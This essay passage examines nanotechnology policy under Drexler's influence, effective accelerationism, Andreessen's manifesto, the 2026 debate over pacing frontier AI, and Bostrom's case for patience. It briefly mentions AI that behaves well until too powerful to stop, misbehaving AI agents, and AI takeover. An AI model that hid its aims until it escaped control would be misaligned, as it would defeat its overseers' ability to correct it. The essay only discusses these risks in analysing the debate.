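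Clinton announced the plan on 21 January 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find tumours only a few cells across. Roco's committee requested $495 million for the first year of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies. By the 2005 fiscal year, eleven agencies were reporting about $1.1 billion in spending, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Agencies did not count this spending consistently, so these sums show the growth only roughly.

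McCray believes utopian predictions helped persuade lawmakers, but his own history gives several other reasons for their support. Members of Congress worried about losing markets to Japan and Europe. The money would support many small research groups, which appealed to people who disliked giant laboratories. Senator Trent Lott hoped for research facilities in states such as his own Mississippi. One participant thought support from the semiconductor industry was critical. The vision probably helped, but McCray's evidence can't show how much of the $495 million resulted from it.

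In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, drew on Drexler's warnings in *Wired* to argue that self-replicating assemblers might threaten humanity, and called for a moratorium on research. McCray found no direct evidence that the article influenced Congress. Drexler opposed a moratorium, holding that the danger of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. Joy's use of his warnings shows that opponents of a technology can take over parts of a vision as easily as its promoters can.

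### What Congress kept

The NNI had been running for three years when Congress gave it a basis in law with the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The Senate passed the Act on 18 November 2003 and the House two days later, according to the legislative history published with its text, and it became law on 3 December. It authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008, including $1.73 billion for the NSF and $1.46 billion for the Department of Energy. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide.

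Congress embraced the promise of nanotechnology and kept Drexler's fears as topics for research, but it did not make funding wait for the findings. It told the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether responsible development required standards or guidelines. The study was to include self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, and defensive technologies.

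Drexler's method fared worse in Congress than his fears did. Congress ordered a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly", a different process in which molecules move about at random until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when water freezes. Drexler wanted machines to put each molecule where an engineer had decided it should go. Congress had heard from Foresight's Peterson, who testified to the House science committee on 9 April 2003, according to the references in an open letter on the institute's website.

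During the debate on the Act, a Democratic representative welcomed an age in which people could make devices "atom by atom", and a Republican senator compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture the same way. The New Atlantis (2005) took both to be describing molecular manufacturing, and objected that virtually all the funding went to more mundane research.

The phrase "atom by atom" doesn't prove much, however. Two IBM researchers had already spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and the government's brochure for the NNI had the phrase in its title. Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler calls building "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation of his idea.

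### Drexler and Smalley

*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003, after both houses had passed the Act, so the exchange could not have changed any votes. But Smalley had already published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

He had argued there that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold whole reactive molecules in position, and their atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without any help. Enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out precise chemistry in living cells, don't need fingers either.

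In response to the comparison, Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water and that biology can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that Drexler's machines would either rely on enzymes and make little beyond the materials of living things, or work without water and need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain only computers, conveyors and devices for positioning molecules, not enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. He argued that holding molecules in the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping those molecules from meeting. Smalley thought the plan failed here, because pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but not the one you want. He expected that very few products could be made reliably this way.

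Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about whether controlling the position of molecules is enough to control how they react, or whether something like an enzyme has to surround and guide them. Drexler relied on theoretical analysis and computer modelling, and Smalley on a chemist's knowledge of how reactions go wrong. Neither cited an experiment that settled the question.

As Baum explains, Smalley also had a motive unrelated to chemistry, because he believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In his last letter, he described reading 30 student essays for a visit to schools near Houston. Nearly half the students thought self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. According to Foresight Institute's *New beginnings in nanotechnology policy*, Drexler later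 played down grey goo to draw attention to threats he considered more serious.

Yet Smalley also thanked Drexler. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. This acknowledgment from one of the NNI's most persuasive advocates is better evidence of borrowing than any similarity between speeches.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and to some extent he got one. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the National Research Council committee chose to consider more ambitious kinds of manufacturing as well. It found that self-assembly works for simple materials and devices but is unlikely to produce complicated ones, because it has no way of correcting errors. Suppose each joint between two parts goes wrong once in 1,000 times. A product with 1,000 joints would be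 perfect about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but one with 10,000 joints would be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts.

The National Academies committee left open whether Drexler's proposals were feasible. It wrote that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that many of the key ideas lacked experimental demonstration and nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the factories he proposed would be. It compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, a fairly generous comparison. But it said the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan, and recommended funding people who could produce experimental demonstrations.

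Foresight announced the result under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Harper, in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Nanotechnologies*, saw little in the report to please "the Drexlerites" and thought Peterson was presenting a disappointment as good news. The headline was accurate, but the report recommended starting with basic experiments, which fell far short of the coordinated engineering effort Drexler wanted.

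### Co-optation or chemistry?

McCray returned to the story in his book *The Visioneers*, which pairs Drexler with Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies. McCray writes that visioneers use their training to make "detailed designs and engineering studies" of the futures they imagine (quoted in *Premature Prophets*, a review of the book). They also build networks of supporters. In McCray's account, Drexler's campaigning raised expectations among business people and journalists (Rain Taxi, *The Visioneers*). The well-funded programmes then gradually excluded him, according to Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*.

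One explanation is that officials adopted Drexler's promise but dropped his conditions. Another is that chemists rejected a proposal they thought unworkable, and funding decisions reflected the science. A review of the book in Distillations describes chemists such as Smalley choosing to advance in small steps with existing tools.

The physicist Richard Jones supports the scientific explanation in *New Dawn Fades?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He argues that Smalley and Roco did not control science worldwide, and that anyone who had made Drexler's vision work would have become famous whatever Smalley thought, yet nobody made it work. This is a strong argument against the idea that a few Americans suppressed a workable technology. It is weaker if Drexler was right that the work needs a large coordinated effort, because a small laboratory then couldn't have succeeded alone.

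Scientists were already scornful of Drexler's proposals in the early 1990s, before Roco designed his programme, so their doubts could have shaped it. But the National Research Council didn't examine the proposals until years after funding began, and even then it called them unproven rather than unworkable. Officials had relied on the informal opinion of the field. They did not exclude Drexler completely, either. At the council's workshop in February 2005, the head of the NNI's coordination office told him that everyone on the NNI considered the subject internationally important, according to Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*. A Foresight Institute roadmap (2007) lists participants from the Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest national laboratories.

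The evidence for co-optation comes mainly from speeches. Lane's self-repairing objects sound like Drexler's, but Clinton's three examples don't obviously need assemblers. If a government wants only stronger materials and better tests for cancer, a warning about self-replicating machines is largely irrelevant to its plans. The case for co-optation would be much stronger if officials had promised things that only assemblers could make while telling the public that assemblers were impossible.

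A vision is co-opted only if it is used for an end its author rejects, and Drexler did not reject federal research on nanotechnology. He objected that the government neglected molecular manufacturing and that Smalley was calming the public with "false claims of impossibility".

Scientific doubt therefore explains the budgets better than co-optation does, though officials probably did use some of Drexler's promises in their speeches. Drafts of the clause on self-assembly, and any letters about it, might show why Congress chose that subject. Congress may have made a scientific judgement, because its scientific advisers thought molecular manufacturing not worth studying. The case for co-optation would be much stronger if companies had asked for that subject because the dangers Drexler described were bad for business.

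### What carries over to AI

Drexler put the promise and the warnings in the same book and helped found an institute to address both, but other people still used one without the other. People who write hopeful visions of AI can expect the same. The case also shows that a vision can come before the funding. Anchor, a commercial publisher, brought out *Engines of Creation* fourteen years before the NNI began, and most of the federal money then went to research Drexler had not proposed.

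But nobody has built an assembler, so it's impossible to tell from this case whether neglecting the warnings would have done any harm. AI systems already exist, so people can check at least some of the promises and warnings against what those systems do. Private investors also pay for much of AI's development, whereas the NNI spent public money that Congress had to approve. Officials who doubted that assemblers were possible could set aside the warnings about them and still promise better materials and medicines. A politician could likewise call AGI impossible and promise only useful software, but would then have to give up the most ambitious promises about AI as well as the most serious warnings.

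## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

Drexler gave his readers warnings as well as promises. Effective accelerationists want people to stop listening to warnings about technology, which they think are a large part of what holds civilisation back.

The movement began on Twitter in May 2022, when someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism". *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several of the first readers asked, in crude terms, what it was. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

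Some of effective accelerationism's ideas predate the movement. The British philosopher Nick Land had long described capitalism as a force that remakes society on its own. Turing Church's sympathetic essay *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces the movement's interest in nanotechnology and mind uploading to the mailing lists of the extropians, an earlier group of technology enthusiasts.

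### The argument from thermodynamics

The pseudonymous Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the theory behind effective accelerationism that July as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that when energy such as sunlight flows through matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that absorb the energy well and give it off as heat. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.

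They then extend the idea to society. They argue that living things multiply because more copies use up energy faster, and that intelligence helps them find resources more quickly than evolution alone could. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation. In their view, people should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe".

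Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary of it, average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. If half the firms in an economy grow by 10 per cent a year and the other half don't grow, average growth begins at 5 per cent and climbs towards 10 as the fast firms make up more of the economy. If every firm grew by 5 per cent, the average would stay at 5. They think regulators make firms more alike and so slow this improvement. They add that regulators use crude models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and can do great damage if they are corrupt.

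*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on a forum related to LessWrong, places the thermodynamic principle at the core of the movement. But the physics gives it less support than Jezos and bayeslord suggest. They cite work by Gavin Crooks, whose theorem compares a process with the same process running backwards. In simplified form:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as its reversal. This helps to explain why eggs break and don't reassemble themselves. But the formula doesn't rank two different futures by how much energy they use. To do that, a physicist would also have to know how easily matter can reach each of them. For example, thermodynamics favours graphite over diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamonds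 last for billions of years because they turn into graphite so slowly.

The principle is also no argument for speed. A fire turns a forest's stored energy into heat far faster than the living trees would. Jezos and bayeslord could fairly answer that a growing civilisation will use more energy than any fire in the long run. But if the long run is what counts, surviving matters far more than reaching that level of energy use a few years early.

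Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen. A reader commenting below the *Notes* imagines a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer, on the grounds that the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The analogy is good because much of medicine is resisting what tends to happen. We can use facts about tendencies to judge which futures are feasible, but we still have to decide which of them we want.

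The argument needs another premise, perhaps that conscious intelligence is valuable and that more of it is better. Verdon seems to accept something like this. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports him saying that a world with less consciousness would have lower value. With this premise, the argument no longer depends on the universe having a will, but it does depend on competition producing conscious minds. Jezos and bayeslord say, without offering evidence, that capable "zombie" intelligences with no inner experience would lose out to conscious ones.

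The same commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets will align AI by themselves. This seems right. A company that sells a disobedient assistant will lose customers, so markets do correct the faults that buyers notice. They are much worse at correcting harm to non-buyers, and they would do nothing about a system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. Fisher's theorem has the same limitation. Selection improves a population by removing its failures, which works when one firm among thousands fails but not when a failure destroys everyone.

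### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues mainly from economics. He co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints". 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* notes that he also had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle.

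In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can sustain it forever, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. He thinks markets direct technology well because buyers and sellers know things that no central planner could. He also believes that intelligence improves everything, and that AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver", will give us much more of it.

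As evidence that innovation helps everyone, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technologies create. This is a good reason to think that past inventions benefited many people besides their inventors. But the figure is an average of how the benefits are shared, and it doesn't measure the harm a particular invention does to people who neither bought nor sold it. Romer worries about this kind of harm from better ways to extract fossil fuel.

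Andreessen is also too confident about jobs. He writes that in a properly free market, comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Under this theory, even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others, because this frees their time for more valuable work. So people may always have something to sell, but it may not pay enough to live on. If an AI system can do a bookkeeper's monthly work for £5, no employer has much reason to pay the bookkeeper more.

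Andreessen and Verdon support the same policy for incompatible reasons, because their hopes for humanity differ. Jezos and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists. Andreessen wants 50 billion people or more, eventually on other planets too, and says that "all the machines work for us". If conscious machines replaced humanity, Andreessen's vision would have failed, while Verdon might consider it a fairly good outcome.

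Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The list groups the study of human extinction with the removal of abuse from websites. He says that the people captured by these ideas suffer from resentment, but he doesn't examine any particular claim about the risks of AI.

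Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, objects that he is a techno-optimist too and has founded two AI companies. To him, optimism means working to address the risks so that the promised benefits arrive, instead of treating people who point out the risks as the enemy. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejects Andreessen's claim that his philosophy isn't political, and a list of enemies that includes socialism, central planning and statism seems clearly political.

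### If we let it

Andreessen writes that AI can save lives "if we let it". The only condition he sets here is that nobody get in the way, which makes the claim boosterism. He ends with the physicist David Deutsch's more demanding view that the future is open and we are all responsible for it. If Deutsch is right, the people building AI could ruin the future through their own mistakes, a possibility Andreessen doesn't discuss.

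Andreessen's vision depends on conditions that he treats as facts. It needs competition, and he counts monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among his enemies, but he also says that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, so nobody has to act against them. It also needs people to stay in control of AI. He asserts that we will always be the masters of technology, though many of the people he calls demoralised worry that we won't be.

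He leaves no room for delay. Unlike many writers of hopeful visions, he does offer a way to check his promises, because he measures abundance by falling prices. If AI spread through the economy but medicine kept getting more expensive, his readers could fairly say he had been wrong. But no one could tell from prices that a company was losing control of its systems.

Andreessen also lists Romer among the patron saints. This is odd, because Romer's optimism depends on an emissions tax, and Andreessen treats "sustainability" as part of the campaign against technology. Andreessen has used Romer's name but left out his conditions. This falls short of co-optation, though, because listing Romer doesn't mean borrowing his vision, and Andreessen may admire his work on growth while disagreeing with him about taxes.

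### The costs of waiting

The manifesto's best argument is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen then calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder", which is absurd, because a regulator who asks for another year of trials doesn't murder the patients the drug would have saved. But those patients do die, and people who call for caution should count those deaths.

In the podcast *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun discussed how an eighteen-month pause in AI development would set back cures for cancer. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the pause delayed all of this benefit by eighteen months, then by a rough estimate 9 million more people would die. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 9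 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.11 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be about 1.1 points.

These thresholds are low, and counting future generations would make them lower. But they are not zero, and an accelerationist can argue that a pause wouldn't reduce the danger at all. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on with fewer precautions, people would die waiting for cures and nobody would be safer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. This is a stronger case than Andreessen's own because it starts from the premise that the danger is serious and addresses whether waiting would help.

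Accelerationists can also point to a long record of false alarms. The Club of Rome was wrong about fossil fuel running out, and grey goo has never appeared. Andreessen's favourite example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States built only a fraction of them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so he is probably right that caution did a great deal of harm here.

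Some past warnings were right. American regulators withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. A history of false alarms is also weak evidence about a disaster that would leave no survivors, because such a disaster could never appear in the historical record.

The investor Joe Lonsdale instead defends e/acc as an antidote to dystopian science fiction. He says that societies tend to work towards the stories they tell about themselves, and that inspiring science fiction of fifty years ago came before the space age. His dates are wrong, since people had already walked on the Moon by then. But advocates of existential hope tell different stories and defend them with the same argument, so anyone who accepts it from them should also accept it from Lonsdale.

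### Andreessen Horowitz's interest

Andreessen Horowitz profits from its stakes in start-ups, and AI is one of its main areas of investment. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the "#1 threat" to such companies. A licence that costs every company the same hurts small ones most, so the firm stands to gain if governments don't require one. The firm has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws, and Ben Horowitz has given money to the Future Vision XPRIZE, a prize for hopeful films. Mike Masnick of Techdirt doubts that the two investors care much about small companies, because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

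None of this refutes the manifesto. Nordhaus's estimate is just as accurate when an investor quotes it, and cheaper medicine would be good for patients whoever got rich from it. Andreessen's financial interest matters where he asks readers to take his word for something. He gives no evidence that people will stay in control of AI, and his firm profits if the public believes they will, so his confidence shouldn't count for much. His choice of examples also deserves some suspicion, since the one environmental disaster he names is the drying of the Aral Sea, which he blames on socialism.

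The same reasoning applies to people who want to slow AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei made his appeal. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the appeal may be sincere but that a slower pace would still benefit the leading companies. If a financial motive were enough to defeat an argument, it would defeat the case for slowing down as well as the case for speeding up.

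### Accelerationists in 2026

Andreessen had political influence before Donald Trump returned to office. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader. In July 2024 he and Horowitz endorsed Trump. They complained about President Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency and said Biden wouldn't meet them. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar from January 2025 to March 2026.

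It is harder to show that accelerationist ideas changed policy. Trump's stated reason for refusing to slow AI down is that the United States must not lose its lead over China, which he could have thought of without reading a manifesto. His backers also haven't always got what they wanted. In June 2026 Masnick wrote that Trump was "shutting down AI", which Andreessen and Horowitz had claimed to be voting against. Access to officials is good evidence that accelerationists had a chance to persuade them, but showing that they succeeded would require tracing a particular decision to their advice.

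Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models while safety work catches up. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that a slower pace was needed, but Trump rejected a slowdown.

Sacks's answer was more careful than Trump's. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier." He said that if their unreleased models are really dangerous, they should slow down themselves and not ask regulators for special treatment. This is consistent with opposing regulation, but not with the manifesto's claim that any deceleration causes deaths, which would include a voluntary one.

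Some accelerationists argue that slowing down could bring advanced AI sooner. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The idea is old in engineering, where a team that rushes can lose more time to accidents than it saves. On this view, whether to slow down depends on what would get us to advanced AI soonest, and the answer could change from year to year.

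Neither Andreessen nor Verdon is known to have replied to Amodei. Andreessen Horowitz had reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 podcast about the manifesto on 1 January 2026, so the firm was evidently still happy to be associated with the manifesto. By September, the president was on the accelerationists' side, but the public was turning against them. In Schneider and colleagues' discussion, Jasmine Sun says anger about data centres had merged with fear of misbehaving AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

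Amodei accepts part of the accelerationist case. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's second essay, from 30 November, in which he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's great benefits. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible. But Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that Andreessen's manifesto doesn't include.

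## Abundance and space settlement in both bodies of writing

For twenty years before Andreessen published his picture of the future, people who worry about human extinction had been writing about a similar one, with cured diseases, enormous populations and space settlement.

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", wrote one of the best-known hopeful visions of the future. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a posthuman, a being that began as a human and has far outgrown human abilities, writes to a present-day human. The posthuman has read all of humanity's libraries and feels a happiness it can't put into words. It exists only as a possible future and asks the reader to help make it real.

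It calls on people to make three changes. The first is to secure life by defeating infection, violence, cancer and ageing, and eventually by moving their minds into something more durable than a body. The second is to expand their minds, because there may be kinds of beauty that nobody can yet perceive. The third is to raise well-being by removing the causes of suffering in the brain.

The abundance in the letter is mostly of experience. Utopians have "immense silos" of pleasure and sprinkle it in their tea. The letter contains no rockets, power stations or settled planets, and it mentions artificial people only in passing. It resembles accelerationist writing mainly in its impatience with disease and the limits of the human body.

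Bostrom also put warnings in the letter. The posthuman compares people who pursue Utopia to moths, and tells them to swerve if they smell their wingtips singeing. It also warns that every emotion has a function, so removing suffering carelessly could damage the mind. But the posthuman also urges people to "redouble your effort", and says that guilt in Utopia is "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner", a line that an accelerationist could use unchanged.

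So the letter has conditions, but they are vague. The posthuman gives no timetable and declines to give political advice, while admitting that politics may be decisive. Readers can't tell from the letter whether Bostrom would want a government to fund an AI laboratory or shut it down.

### Energy, people and stars

The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, comes closer to Andreessen's imagery. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is mostly about how humanity might destroy itself, but ends with what humanity could become if it doesn't. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now attacks the movement, quotes some of the book's grandest lines in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Ord writes of a "vast and glorious" future, and thinks that keeping humanity as it is for ever might squander most of its potential. The lines are Ord's own, but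 Torres picked them to show a likeness, so they aren't a fair sample of the book.

In an appendix, Ord uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they control the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He adds a level for the whole universe. He estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly one ten-thousandth of the planet's full capacity.

Andreessen proposes to bring everyone up to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. By Ord's figures, multiplying today's 12 trillion watts by 1,000 would take a tenth of the planet's capacity, and with 50 billion people instead of 8 billion it would take more than 60 per cent. Neither estimate includes the extra energy poor countries would need to catch up. Fusion plants could perhaps supply the energy, but at that scale their waste heat would rival the heat the Earth gets from the sun,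 so his programme would eventually have to expand beyond the planet.

Jezos and bayeslord look to space for a similar reason. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they point out that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and they expect minds to move into machines to reach it. William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism with Ord, argues on moral grounds that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation is better in proportion to its size. Torres also quotes this argument.

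| Image | Hopeful wording | Action drawn from it | Accelerationist wording | Action drawn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Ord: "10,000 times less than the full capacity of our planet" | Protect humanity's chance to use the rest | Andreessen: "increase our energy 1,000x" | Build fission and fusion plants, and let nobody outlaw them |
| Population | MacAskill: "twice as large is twice as good" | Avoid extinction and settle space | Andreessen: "dramatically underpopulated" | Let markets and technology make room for more people |
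| The stars | Ord: "vast and glorious" | Reduce existential risk first | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*: "spread to the stars" | Speed up the move to machine minds |
| Disease and death | Bostrom: "Your body is a deathtrap" | Do research on ageing | Andreessen: "in the stone age" (of medicine) | Don't slow AI down |
| Minds beyond ours | Bostrom: "the mind's cellars have no ceilings" | Enlarge the mind, with care | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*: "an awfully anthropocentric view" (of keeping to the human form) | Stop clinging to the human form |

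Most of the quoted phrases would fit in either body of writing. The actions the two recommend differ sharply on space settlement but hardly at all on disease, where Bostrom is as impatient as Andreessen.

The writers also don't divide neatly into two camps. Bostrom is closer to Verdon than Andreessen is on what people should become. Andreessen says he is no utopian, lists Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies, and wants to take people as they are, while Bostrom would like to rebuild their brains.

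### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom gave his view on speed five years before the letter, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The paper begins with suns lighting empty rooms and unused energy disappearing into black holes. He argues that an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so humanity loses something with every moment before it settles space.

Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10²³ lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10¹³ lives. He cautiously gives the figure as "over ten trillion" lives per second.

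The loss is far larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom uses estimates that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, for a loss of 10³⁸ lives per century across the supercluster, or about 10²⁹ per second. He sets aside an even higher estimate because no known technology could use all the lost energy.

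Bostrom's argument so far resembles accelerationist writing. He says that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, appear to have an argument for "the greatest possible urgency of technological development", but he draws a different lesson because humanity might never settle space at all.

Let V be the value of a settled future, T the number of years for which the resources would last, d the delay in years, and p the chance that humanity gets there. If the value builds up evenly over time, then:

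Expected value = p × V × (1 − d/T)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T were only one billion years, a delay of ten million years would make the last factor 0.99, reducing the value by one per cent. A longer T would make the loss smaller. Now suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of getting there, and that the delay raises this to 81 per cent. The expected value rises from 0.8V to 0.81 × 0.99V, or about 0.802V, so the delay is worthwhile even though it lasts more than thirty times as long as our species has existed.

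This is why Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Each second of delay loses ten trillion potential lives, but that is a tiny fraction of the total, because a billion years contain about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The number of lives doesn't affect the comparison, because it scales both the loss from delay and the gain from lower risk. His conclusion would therefore hold even if he had overestimated the supercluster's population a millionfold.

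By the same formula, an eighteen-month pause in AI development would reduce the value by at most about 1.5 billionths, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by that much. That threshold is about 750,000 times lower than the 0.11 percentage points needed when only people now alive count. Bostrom's argument for patience therefore gets nearly all its force from counting people who don't exist yet.

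Bostrom also considers the view that we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by an average of 40 years for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a huge disaster, but Bostrom puts it in the same range as poverty and disease, so it wouldn't outweigh every other concern. He then adds that some people now alive might survive to enjoy a settled universe, perhaps for billions of years. They would gain a great deal from faster progress, because they need the technology to arrive before they die of old age, but they would also lose a great deal in a catastrophe. Someone who holds this view has to balance speed against safety.

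### What an accelerationist has to deny

Accelerationists who share the hope of filling the stars with life have to reject some step of this argument, because it otherwise supports patience. Verdon rejects the claim of danger, and Torres quotes him putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Near zero isn't low enough, because by Bostrom's arithmetic, removing even a one-in-a-million risk would justify a delay of up to a thousand years. For haste to be the better choice, Verdon would need to be confident that each year of delay would remove less than about a one-in-a-billion risk, and nobody has evidence that precise about a machine that doesn't exist.

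The accelerationists' best reply is to deny that slowing down makes anyone safer. Verdon holds that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", and MacAskill also worries that stagnation could raise the risk of extinction. A world that stops developing AI still faces nuclear weapons and pandemics, and may lack the tools to deal with them. Torres reports that accelerationists also favour releasing powerful AI openly, so that many good systems can restrain a bad one. If the accelerationists are right, Bostrom's maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", is a reason to hurry. His arithmetic shows that safety matters more than speed, but not which policy is safer. That depends on evidence about AI that nobody could have had in 2003 and that people still dispute.

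An accelerationist could instead care less about the distant future. If we discount future value by one per cent a year, a one-year delay loses about one per cent of the total, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces risk by most of a percentage point. Counting only people alive today has a similar effect. This is a respectable position, and Andreessen's complaint about preventable deaths fits it well. But someone who takes it can't also cite the billions who might live on other planets as a reason to hurry. Andreessen uses both arguments and doesn't seem to notice the tension.

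The last option is to deny that an AI takeover would be a loss. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers threats to intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include machines, but he counts it as a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replace us. Even if Jezos and bayeslord are probably right that conscious machines would prevail, Bostrom could answer that taking another century to make sure would be a tiny loss compared with filling the galaxies with machines that feel nothing. Post-humanists should therefore be among the people most willing to wait.

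### One family of ideologies?

Timnit Gebru and Torres think the quarrel over speed hides a deeper agreement. Their name for the shared outlook, TESCREAL, stands for seven ideologies:

- Transhumanism, the wish to enhance human beings through technology.
- Extropianism, a libertarian version of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will transform history.
- Cosmism, the hope of spreading minds through space and redesigning whole galaxies.
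- Rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

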